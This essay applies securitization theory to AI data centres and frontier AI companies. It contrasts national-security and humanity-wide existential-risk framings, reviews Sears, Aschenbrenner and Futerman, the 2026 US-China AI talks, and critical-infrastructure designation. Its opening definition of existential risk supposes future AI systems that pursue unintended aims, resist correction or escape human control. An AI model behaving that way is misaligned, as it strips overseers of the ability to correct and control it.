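# Data centres and AI companies as security threats, and the link to existential-risk arguments

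## What it means to treat something as a security matter

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of computers that companies use to make and run AI systems. The computers contain specialised chips, hundreds of thousands of them at the largest sites, and most of the rest of the site powers and cools them. Companies use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run the finished model for customers. A large site draws as much electricity as a city, and is conspicuous, expensive and impossible to move.

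A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies and the data centres they use often have different owners, since a frontier company may rent its computing from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. Most data centres are not used to train frontier models at all. A government may therefore distrust an AI company without objecting to the data centres it uses. When a town opposes a data centre, its concern may be noise and water use, regardless of whose models run there.

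An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The loss must be permanent, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed few people. Those who argue that AI poses an existential risk mostly have in mind future systems that are better than people at planning and research, pursue aims their makers did not intend, and resist correction. Some also include deliberate misuse, such as someone designing a pathogen with an AI system's help.

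Scholars of international relations have a theory about what happens in politics when people with authority make existential-risk arguments, or quite different arguments about spies and saboteurs. Whether the existential-risk arguments are sound is a separate question.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard account of the theory. Scholars call the three the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where the approach developed.

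Securitization theory began as a reaction to researchers who, in the 1980s, wanted to extend the idea of security beyond military defence to the environment, welfare and migration. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that if security covers every human need, anything can be a security problem and the concept loses its content. He also worried that, because the word "security" has long been associated with defence and the state, a campaigner who calls pollution a security problem encourages people to think in terms of threats and defences and to give the state a leading role, which he thought was not always an improvement.

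So Wæver asked what a speaker does by using the word "security", rather than what really threatens people. He drew on an idea from the philosophy of language, the speech act, which is an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. He argued that a state representative who says "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block some development. He also saw the danger that those in power can use this claim to gain control of an issue for their own ends.

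The 1998 book turned this idea into a framework with distinct parts. Its starting point is a scale. Some issues lie outside politics altogether; some are political, which means that governments debate them and spend money on them under the usual rules; and some have gone beyond the usual rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, has the elements of the last shift, which come in roughly this order:

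1. An actor with authority speaks. This is usually a minister, a government or a member of some military or economic elite, whose word on the subject carries weight.
2. The actor names a referent object, the thing said to be in danger and to have a legitimate claim to survival. Most often this is the state. It can also be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate, and where it is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole, scholars speak of macrosecuritization.
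3. The actor presents some development as an urgent threat to the existence of that object.
4. An audience accepts the claim. Until it does, there is only a "securitizing move", an attempt that may fail.
5. Measures that the normal rules would have excluded become acceptable, such as war, large-scale surveillance or the suspension of civil rights.

The audience is the least obvious of these parts, since it need not be the public. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a survey of the research, illustrates this with Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which the political scientist Paul Roe had studied. Tony Blair, the prime minister, failed to win over the public, who could have given him moral support, but he won the vote in Parliament. Only Parliament could give him a formal mandate, and that was enough for the war to go ahead. The paper therefore advises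 researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act.

The Copenhagen School uses "existential threat" to mean a threat to the existence of whatever the speaker wants to protect. In this sense, a hostile takeover is an existential threat to a company. Existential risk is a separate concept that concerns humanity and its whole future. People debating AI use both expressions, sometimes in the same speech, so a listener can easily mistake a claim about the survival of a nation's industry for one about the survival of the species.

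### Why the number of deaths does not settle it

An example from Gideon Futerman, who writes on AI and existential risk, shows that the size of a harm may count for little when a state decides whether to treat it as a security matter. Country A builds a coal-fired power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills on average ten of B's citizens every year. Almost everyone would think it insane for B to bomb the plant. If A instead fired a missile across the border and killed five people, B might well bomb the launch site, and many governments would consider that the expected response. The plant kills a hundred people over a decade, twenty times as many as the missile, yet B's leaders would deal with it through negotiation or a court and consider military action only over the missile.

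The two cases differ in more than how people talk about them. A missile is evidence of hostile intent, and more missiles may follow, whereas the plant's owners want electricity, and next year's deaths will probably number about ten again. The example therefore doesn't prove that threats exist only in how people talk. It does show that people sort harms into kinds before they count them, and that the kind determines which responses they will consider. Wæver's essay suggests how they do this sorting. In the classical sense, a security problem is one that can undercut a state's political order and so change the terms of every other question. A missile easily fits that description, and smog hardly does.

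Finding that an issue has been securitized therefore does not show whether it is dangerous. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply the theory to American statements about AI and write that securitizing an issue means persuading people that it threatens a state's survival, whether or not it does. The Iraq war is again the standard example. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but the stockpiles did not exist.

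A danger can also be real and still fail to move any audience, though writers on the subject stress this less. Someone who says that an official has securitized AI is therefore not accusing the official of lying or exaggerating, and is not always criticizing the official at all. Most of the Copenhagen School would rather see issues handled by ordinary politics, but Critical Legal Thinking notes that some of their critics think the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitize it. Some people think the same about AI.

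### Four meanings of AI infrastructure as a security matter

People who call AI infrastructure a security matter can mean at least four different things. The parts of the theory help to separate these meanings, because each involves a different view of what is in danger and who threatens it.

People who call data centres a security matter may mean that they are assets to protect. The referent object is then the data centre, or the economy that depends on it, and the threats are thieves, hackers, saboteurs and power failures. In 2024, for example, the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that energy and water systems already had.

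People who call a data centre a security matter may mean that it is a target in war. A state might fire missiles at a data centre because the enemy's army runs its intelligence software there. The attacker wants to destroy the building to protect its own forces or its own survival, while the defender sees the building as an asset.

People who call something a security matter may mean that it is a source of danger, because of who supplies it or what it can do. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) gives the example of American warnings that Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. Max points out that the warnings' success depends on whether European companies, voters and policymakers accept them, and many of these have commercial reasons not to. Arguments that AI could cause human extinction also present it as a source of danger, but in these the danger is to humanity and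 comes from the AI system itself.

People may also mean that the infrastructure's opponents are the danger. A police intelligence office uses the word "security" in this way when it circulates a bulletin about possible violence by people who object to a planned data centre.

The phrase "data centres as security threats" conflates several different claims. Read literally, it covers only the case in which the data centre is the source of danger. But a headline writer may also use it for a story about an arson attack, where the data centre is the victim, or about police files on protesters, where the supposed threat is a group of citizens. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. An arson attack is a good reason to post guards, but it is no reason to think that the data centre endangers its neighbours, and only a weak reason to think that people who speak against it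 at planning meetings are dangerous.

These meanings can also conflict over a single site, even when both sides are sincere. Someone who believes that AI may end humanity sees a large data centre as the source of the danger and would support inspecting or closing it. A police analyst who reads that person's leaflet may see the writer as the danger and the data centre as the thing to protect, and would support putting the writer under surveillance.

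### When strong language is only strong language

The main objection to the theory is that it makes securitization appear nearly everywhere. Politicians routinely declare crises and wars on things, and almost any forceful statement about policy names something valuable and something that threatens it. A careless analyst could find many apparent examples in official writing on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme in twenty-five American texts from government agencies, technical organisations and news media. They applied the label "security" 1,367 times and "threat" 383 times, yet two of the texts, including a State Department statement on AI, contained no securitizing language. These counts don't measure whether the texts persuaded anyone or had any effect.

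Defenders of the theory usually reply that talk is never enough. An analyst also has to show that a relevant audience accepted the threat as real and that exceptional measures followed. If neither happened, the speech was either a failed attempt to make the issue a security matter or not an attempt at all.

The reply is a good one, but it is stricter than the book it defends. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, Floyd (2016) found the 1998 book inconsistent about whether securitization requires emergency action. One passage lists emergency action among the components of securitization, but the page before requires only that someone argue for the existential threat, not that an emergency measure be adopted. It is also hard to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. Balzacq and colleagues complain that the book requires a claim to gain "resonance" with its audience without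 explaining how a researcher would recognise it. Some scholars use a change of policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees, and it is unclear how large a change should count.

Floyd offers a usable definition of the exceptional, at least for liberal democracies. It covers new laws and new emergency powers that are permissible only because of the threat, as well as a state's use of its existing security apparatus on an issue new to that apparatus. By that standard, a counter-terrorism office that began to monitor opponents of data centres might well count as exceptional even if no legislature had passed anything, while a planning board that refused a building permit under its ordinary rules would not.

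Floyd goes further and drops both the audience and the exceptional measure. For her, securitization requires only that an actor identifies a threat, that the actor or someone under the actor's orders then behaves differently, and that the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. She argues that scholars should not dictate to officials what counts as security. But her definition seems too broad for judging whether somebody's rights have suffered, since routine police work would count as securitization whenever an officer explained it by a threat, and the original objection would apply again in full.

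Her requirement of a stated justification, however, is worth adding to the strict version. It closes a gap she found in a proposal by another scholar, Mark Salter, who treats new executive powers as evidence of securitization even though the government may have wanted those powers anyway. Suppose a minister warns in spring that AI could cause human extinction, and in autumn issues an order extending the surveillance of activists. The timing doesn't show that the warning was used to justify the surveillance, because the minister may have been responding to a burglary or a foreign spy. There is a case for that link only if the minister, or the order itself, gives the danger from AI as the reason.

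Floyd also distinguishes a securitizing move from a securitizing request. Only someone who can act on a threat, or order others to act, can make a move. Campaigners and scientists who want a government to act make requests, which have no effect until someone with power takes them up. A government's move also does not cover the actions of everyone who agrees with it. In Floyd's example, a government declares a political group a threat to national security, and a militia sets out to kill the group's members without instructions from the government. Floyd considers the killings a crime rather than part of the government's securitization.

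## How danger to the nation differs from danger to humanity

Governments hear two claims about AI and survival. One is that a rival country may pull ahead in AI and use its lead to dominate or attack. The other is that AI may end or cripple humanity, either by escaping human control or by helping someone build a weapon that kills on a vast scale. A government that accepted either claim could justify measures far outside ordinary politics, but the measures would often differ and would sometimes be opposites.

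### Five points of difference

The contrast is clearest when each claim is in its pure form, which few speakers keep to for long.

| | Danger to the nation | Danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| What is in danger | A state, its military strength and its economic lead | Everyone alive, and the generations after them |
| What the threat is | A rival state, its spies, or dependence on its technology | AI systems that nobody can control, or the harm people could do with AI |
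| Who must act | The national government, its armed forces and domestic companies | The major powers together, since there is no world government |
| What measures follow | Faster development, secrecy, export controls, military use | Limits on development, common safety rules, inspection |
| What rivals are | Enemies | Partners facing the same danger, even if nobody trusts them |

A danger to humanity is also a danger to the nation, because the nation's citizens would die with everyone else. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues, in discussing nuclear weapons, that a state that fails to protect humanity also undermines the central aim of national security, which is survival. But protecting the nation and protecting humanity can seem to require different policies. Slowing AI development might lower the chance that somebody loses control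 of a dangerous system, but it might also let a rival catch up. An official who fears mainly for the nation will refuse to slow down, while one who fears mainly for humanity may agree to it, although both would consider extinction a disaster for their country.

National measures are also much easier to take. A state has ministers, an army and a budget, and an export ban works without the rival's consent. A limit on the most powerful AI systems would have to bind American companies as well as Chinese ones, so several governments would have to accept it at once. Buzan and Wæver, who developed the idea of macrosecuritization in a 2009 article, thought that people also rally more durably around a state or a civilisation than around humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that this is because members of a state or a civilisation can define themselves against a clear outsider. Humanity has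 no such outsider, unless people come to see AI as one.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Speakers can present a danger to the nation or to humanity as either a threat or a risk. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, drew this distinction in a 2012 article on climate policy. A threat leads directly to harm, usually through an enemy who intends it. A risk is a set of conditions under which harm could happen later, often without an enemy. Later researchers added ordinary politics as a third category for comparison.

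The theft of an AI model can illustrate all three. In a threat-based framing, a particular foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the model, and the government must stop it, if necessary in secret and without the usual constraints. In a risk-based framing, weak security at AI companies makes theft possible for anyone, so regulators should require precautions such as audits and strict access controls, and keep requiring them because the risk never falls to zero. In ordinary politics, security costs money and slows research, and legislators weigh these drawbacks against the benefits as they would for any other industry.

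Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give an example of where ordinary politics might end. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and safety tests. They consider this ordinary regulation, of a kind drug makers and airlines already face. They think the government could probably register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability only after people had come to see AI as a security matter.

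Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based framing to threat-based framing, and it sounds milder, because regulators can manage a risk for decades without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are less comfortable with it because risks can be distant and uncertain, so a government that applies security measures to risks can apply them to far more things than one that responds only to looming threats. When the danger is to all of humanity, and the possibility of a future catastrophe is enough by itself to justify action, it is hard to see where the measures would stop. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept part of this criticism, conceding that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to watch themselves.

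The word "risk" doesn't reliably show how a speaker is framing the danger. Someone who speaks of "existential risk" may go on to describe an imminent threat that calls for emergency action, or to ask for better safety standards.

### A study of twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how American institutions frame AI. Of their twenty-five texts, those from the news media came from CNN and *The New York Times*. They chose texts by people or institutions with the standing to influence public debate, and say that they deliberately kept some that complicated their expectations. They labelled the texts with thirty codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial round of reading.

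After "security", the most frequent code was "risk", with 1,135 uses, against 575 for "militarization", 457 for "regulation" and 255 for "adversary". "Regulation" appeared in the same passage as "risk" 66 times, as "threat" 7 times and as "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times but never with "catastrophic". In these texts, at least, writers discussed catastrophe and military competition in different passages.

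The study's best-known comparison is between Biden's 2023 order and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order, and "risk" alone accounted for 42.24% of the order's codings. The study also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report, which gave the report a clear antagonist. It classifies the order as risk-based and the report as threat-based, though both are about protecting the United States.

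They offer two explanations. Bodies with a security mandate may tend to see threats, while administrative departments may tend to see risks to manage. The party in power may also matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They consider this explanation inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 on the government's own use of AI mostly fits the risk-based pattern.

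A simpler explanation is that the documents had different subjects. Congress set up the commission to study AI and national security, so its members could hardly avoid writing about the armed forces. The problem is more obvious with a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background papers for legislators. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of its codings, the highest figure the study gives for any document. But a survey of military AI would contain many passages on that subject whatever the writer's views. The references to China are better evidence of a threat-based framing, because they show whom the commission had in mind.

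Most of the scientists and technical organisations named humanity as the thing to protect. The clearest cases were three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. These statements warned of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity and called for research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify them as risk-based macrosecuritization. They classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based. This is debatable, because the statement names no enemy and asks only that governments and others make the problem a global priority. By the study's own definitions, it could as easily be risk-based. Even some writers who rejected talk of extinction described AI as a global problem that put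 humanity at risk.

Two texts in this group broke the pattern by presenting China as the danger. *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI investment firm. Project 2025 is a policy agenda from American conservative organisations. It is an odd fit among scientific and technical texts, and classifying it elsewhere would have made the scientists look more united.

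Twenty-five texts are too few to show how common each framing is in the US government, let alone in the country. The main comparison rests on two documents that appeared four years apart. The article reports no check on whether a second coder would have labelled the passages the same way. The meetings between Chinese and Western scientists exist to promote cooperation, so their statements were always likely to refer to humanity. All the texts predate Trump's second term and therefore most of the events that matter here. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and has its own views on how governments should treat such risks. The study is still good evidence that both framings existed inside one government, and that officials could talk about national security without talking about enemies.

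### Sears on why protecting humanity fails

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied what happens when the two claims compete. In his 2020 article *Existential Security*, he proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humankind, which he thought necessary because people can now cause the collapse of civilisation or their own extinction. In his later doctoral thesis, he asked why states so rarely act on such dangers. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his summary of the argument, which follows.

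Nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so action depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, people who present a danger as a threat to humanity compete with people who present it as a matter of national power. If the first group prevails, the powers may agree on extraordinary measures, but if the second does, each power protects its own position and macrosecuritization fails because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thought three conditions influence which group wins: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what political leaders believe about the threats.

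He tested this on three cases. The first was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which ended in 1946. The United States proposed an international authority but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb until the Americans gave up theirs. The second was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which states agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. The third was AI since 2014.

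The argument is plausible and fits the atomic case well, but it could become circular. Sears counted an attempt as a failure if states did not respond strongly enough to remove the danger. If a researcher then takes the weak response as proof that the national view prevailed, the theory explains nothing. Testing the theory requires separate evidence of what leaders believed and said before the outcome was known.

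The biological weapons case also supports the theory less than it appears to. The United States gave up its own programme before the treaty, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that it did so to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. A decision made for national reasons therefore made everybody safer. The treaty did not end the danger either. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons work after signing.

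### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay made Sears's thesis a current issue for people who work on AI safety. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks the first country to build it will have a decisive military advantage, possibly even over nuclear-armed opponents. He therefore wants the US government to run the effort as a national project and keep it ahead of China's.

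In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), posted a month later under the user name Deogin, Gideon Futerman replied that this was exactly the kind of thinking Sears had blamed for past failures. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", 3 refer to an "existential race" with China and only 1 clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity. The scenario that most worries Aschenbrenner is the theft of a crucial AI model by China or another adversary.

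Word counts are crude evidence, especially when they are this small, and "national security" is also the name of a policy field. But Futerman's reading doesn't depend on them. Aschenbrenner makes his concern for the nation explicit when he writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He is concerned about others too, since he also warns against mishandling the technology and often speaks of the free world as a whole. That alliance is larger than a state, so this framing could also count as macrosecuritization in the Copenhagen School's terms. But the alliance still has an enemy, as each bloc had in the Cold War, and Futerman thinks that in practice the framing leads to the same policies as nationalism.

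More ambitiously, he claims that such writing helps cause the race it describes. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being first, they will find it very hard to slow down, even with a comfortable lead. As precedents, he cites the Americans' continued work on the atomic bomb after the German bomb project had failed, and their Cold War fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. He adds that if Aschenbrenner is right about the costs, only a huge government programme could build superintelligence soon, so persuading the government to start one would bring the danger closer. And if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival that expected it to be built would have a reason to attack first.

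The first of two serious replies is that action for the nation can also protect humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears an attack with an AI-designed pathogen and therefore makes AI developers limit what their models can do in biology. Its motive is national, but other countries become safer too. Even a measure against a rival can have this effect. If the US government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the same precautions would help to keep the models from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice between nation and humanity matters less than how a government describes the threat and what it then does. This weakens Futerman's case, which relies heavily on what Aschenbrenner wants to protect. But Aschenbrenner's position is still open to criticism, because they also think that a government intent on beating its rivals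 will take less care and find agreements harder to reach.

Aschenbrenner gives the other reply in his essay, which is that agreements may be unstable. Cold War treaties left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. In a close race to superintelligence, a country that broke an agreement might gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond, and each side would fear that the other was about to try. Futerman rightly complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a single phrase, but this argument against treaties deserves an answer.

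Futerman gives part of the reason an agreement on superintelligence might succeed even though the 1946 talks on nuclear weapons failed. The United States already had the bomb in 1946, and the talks failed largely over who would disarm first. Nobody yet has superintelligence, so no state would have to give up a weapon it already has. A project that needs vast sums and conspicuous buildings would also be hard to hide, and the threat of retaliation might hold an agreement together if each side could monitor the other well enough. Much depends on that monitoring, since the Soviet biological programme shows how a treaty can fail when nobody inspects. The Soviet laboratories were easier to conceal than a large data centre, but inspectors can't tell from a data centre's size what its computers are doing.

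### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two countries with the most advanced AI, met twice in the autumn of 2026. Their meetings are a rough test of Sears's thesis. If he was right, governments that see AI mainly as a contest would keep competing and would not agree to any limit on either side's progress.

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House afterwards announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the talks and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that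 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The American announcement refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Readers who know the term from the debate about extinction might wrongly think that the White House had accepted that AI could outgrow human control. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government statement that is nearly identical to the American one except that it has "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "SI". Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

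Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It resembles one from 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

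Bessent's interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains both ways of thinking. He said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

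Sears would have expected much of this. Neither government announced any limit on how powerful its AI systems may become, and the Americans tightened their chip restrictions in the same week as the summit. The agreements do count against a cruder version of the thesis, in which rivals cannot cooperate at all. But rivals make agreements of this kind for their own protection, since a state can want to avoid an accidental war without caring about humanity. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and went on competing for decades.

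It is less clear that rivalry stopped the two governments from going further. Trump may have refused limits on AI because he feared that China would win, or because he did not believe that AI was very dangerous. Sears's theory fits both explanations, since leaders' beliefs are one of its three conditions, and the talks don't show which is right. Xi's words are closer to the language of danger to humanity, but he gave up little by saying them, and a country that is behind has a national reason to favour common limits. Bessent thought that China was probably many years behind in chips. The talks best support a modest version of Sears's claim, that rivals can cooperate, but mainly on measures that don't weaken either side's position.

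### Four possible links

Arguments about extinction can be connected with a security measure in at least four ways. A single measure may involve more than one. Many involve none, such as chip export restrictions that a government imposes solely to stay ahead of a rival.

1. Extinction risk is the stated reason for the measure. The official who takes it, or the text that orders it, says that its purpose is to reduce the chance of human extinction or permanent ruin. It is not enough that somebody warned of extinction shortly beforehand, or that the official mentioned unspecified "risks", as the two governments did in September 2026.

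2. Somebody borrows the language of extinction for a national aim, as in the phrase "existential race". One way to detect this is to suppose that AI could never escape human control but that a rival country could still overtake one's own. If the case for the measure would be just as strong, then the danger to humanity is not what supports it.

3. One measure serves both aims. Protecting an AI model from foreign spies may also keep it from terrorists, and a channel for reporting incidents may prevent both a national humiliation and a war. The benefit to humanity can be real even if no official had it in mind. For the same reason, the benefit is no evidence that arguments about extinction persuaded anyone.

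4. Officials treat belief in extinction risk as a warning sign. The police analyst who sees the author of a leaflet as the danger is an example, and may think the author's belief absurd. In this case the argument about extinction does not justify the measure to anyone. It is the reason why a person who accepts the argument comes under suspicion.

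## Data centres as assets the state protects

Governments can protect data centres by declaring them critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. The declaration mainly settles which officials are responsible for the sites' security and brings the owners into a group that exchanges warnings with those officials. It does not provide military guards. Britain gave data centres this status in 2024. In the United States, campaigners were still asking for it in November 2026, while critics feared it would lead to surveillance of people who oppose AI.

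### The British designation

On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure. The government said this would better protect health records, financial data and data from people's phones from cyberattacks, environmental disasters and IT blackouts. Ordinary data centres hold all of this data, so the case for the designation did not depend on AI. The designation was also part of a drive for economic growth. On the same day, Kyle unveiled a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Recognizes Data Centers as Critical National Infrastructure*.

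Britain classes data centres as "critical national infrastructure", and they were the first addition to that category since 2015. The category covers things whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, national security or the functioning of the state, according to Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*, a law firm's guide for data centre owners.

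The owners gained a team of senior officials to monitor and anticipate threats, and a promise of government help in an emergency. They acquired no new legal duties, and *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"*, a guide from the law firm CMS, notes that the status brought no immediate change in legislation. Binding duties need an act of Parliament, and in November 2025 the government introduced a bill to bring large data centres under existing rules on cyber security and incident reporting.

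### The American position

National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden issued on April 30, 2024, divides critical infrastructure in the United States into sixteen sectors, such as energy, water and dams. Each sector has a lead agency that works with companies in the sector and coordinates the government's response to incidents. Data centres have no sector of their own. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a think tank, explains that they fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, so no single agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on one.

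The Trump administration has since moved to protect AI in other ways. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026 asked developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, and told security agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cyber security. A presidential memorandum issued days later directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

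The government keeps more than one list of what it considers critical. In August it revised its national security strategy for science and technology and removed data centres from the strategy's list of "critical and emerging technologies". TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* presented this as a demotion, but noted that AI was still a priority and that data storage had moved to another part of the document. The technologies list guides research funding and export policy, and removing something from it does not change the separate list of sixteen infrastructure sectors.

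On November 20, Boguslaw (2026) described industry groups' continuing campaign for a designation in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. Less than a week later, the White House announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The government can include data centres in such work through existing sectors, without creating a new one.

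### What a company gets and what it owes

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the central agency in the American system. It leads eight of the sixteen sectors and coordinates across the rest. A designation gives companies access to CISA's help, often free of charge. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists security software, help responding to attacks, and up-to-the-minute threat intelligence. The status also influences which industries agencies prioritise when resources are short.

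Designation as critical infrastructure does not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* describes a "bargain" once suggested by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose a national cyber strategy. Companies running critical infrastructure would report cyberattacks to CISA and in return get government help and some protection from liability. Any liability protection companies have had comes from separate statutes, two of which matter most here.

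The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies give each other and the government technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile computer. Nobody can sue a company for sharing these if it follows the act's rules, and companies that share them with competitors do not break antitrust law. The act covers private companies whether or not they belong to a critical sector. Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and then extended it only until September 30, 2026. The American Security Project wanted a permanent replacement.

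The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 relies on the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors. It requires companies to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, though CISA was still writing the detailed rules in June 2026. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report. Making AI one of these sectors would make it much easier to write reporting rules for AI companies, and reporting is probably the most definite new duty they would face as a result.

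Companies also need a place to talk with each other and with officials. A federal advisory council gave them a protected one until the Trump administration abolished it in 2025. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that industry groups acting on their own lack the government intelligence and antitrust immunity they used to have, according to CyberMaterial, a cyber security digest. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, which lets CISA call meetings at short notice and the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

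Designation does not automatically bring security standards either. The American Security Project writes that a lead agency can set minimum requirements for its sector. But both it and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the other main proponent of designation, ask for new security baselines as a further step. The latter wants Congress to order an audit of AI data centres and the development of enforceable standards.

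### AI and CISA's four tests

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA has proposed four tests for deciding whether an industry should be its own critical infrastructure sector: whether it is a coherent group of assets with common functions, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules fail to manage its risks adequately, and whether it would benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

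*The Invisible Backbone*, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, argues that AI passes all four. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, published it in August 2026.

Kelly and Maksimov divide the AI sector into model development, computing facilities, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The main purpose of all four is to build or run AI systems. Other infrastructure counts as part of the sector if its owner built it for AI, so a power plant on a data centre campus would count.

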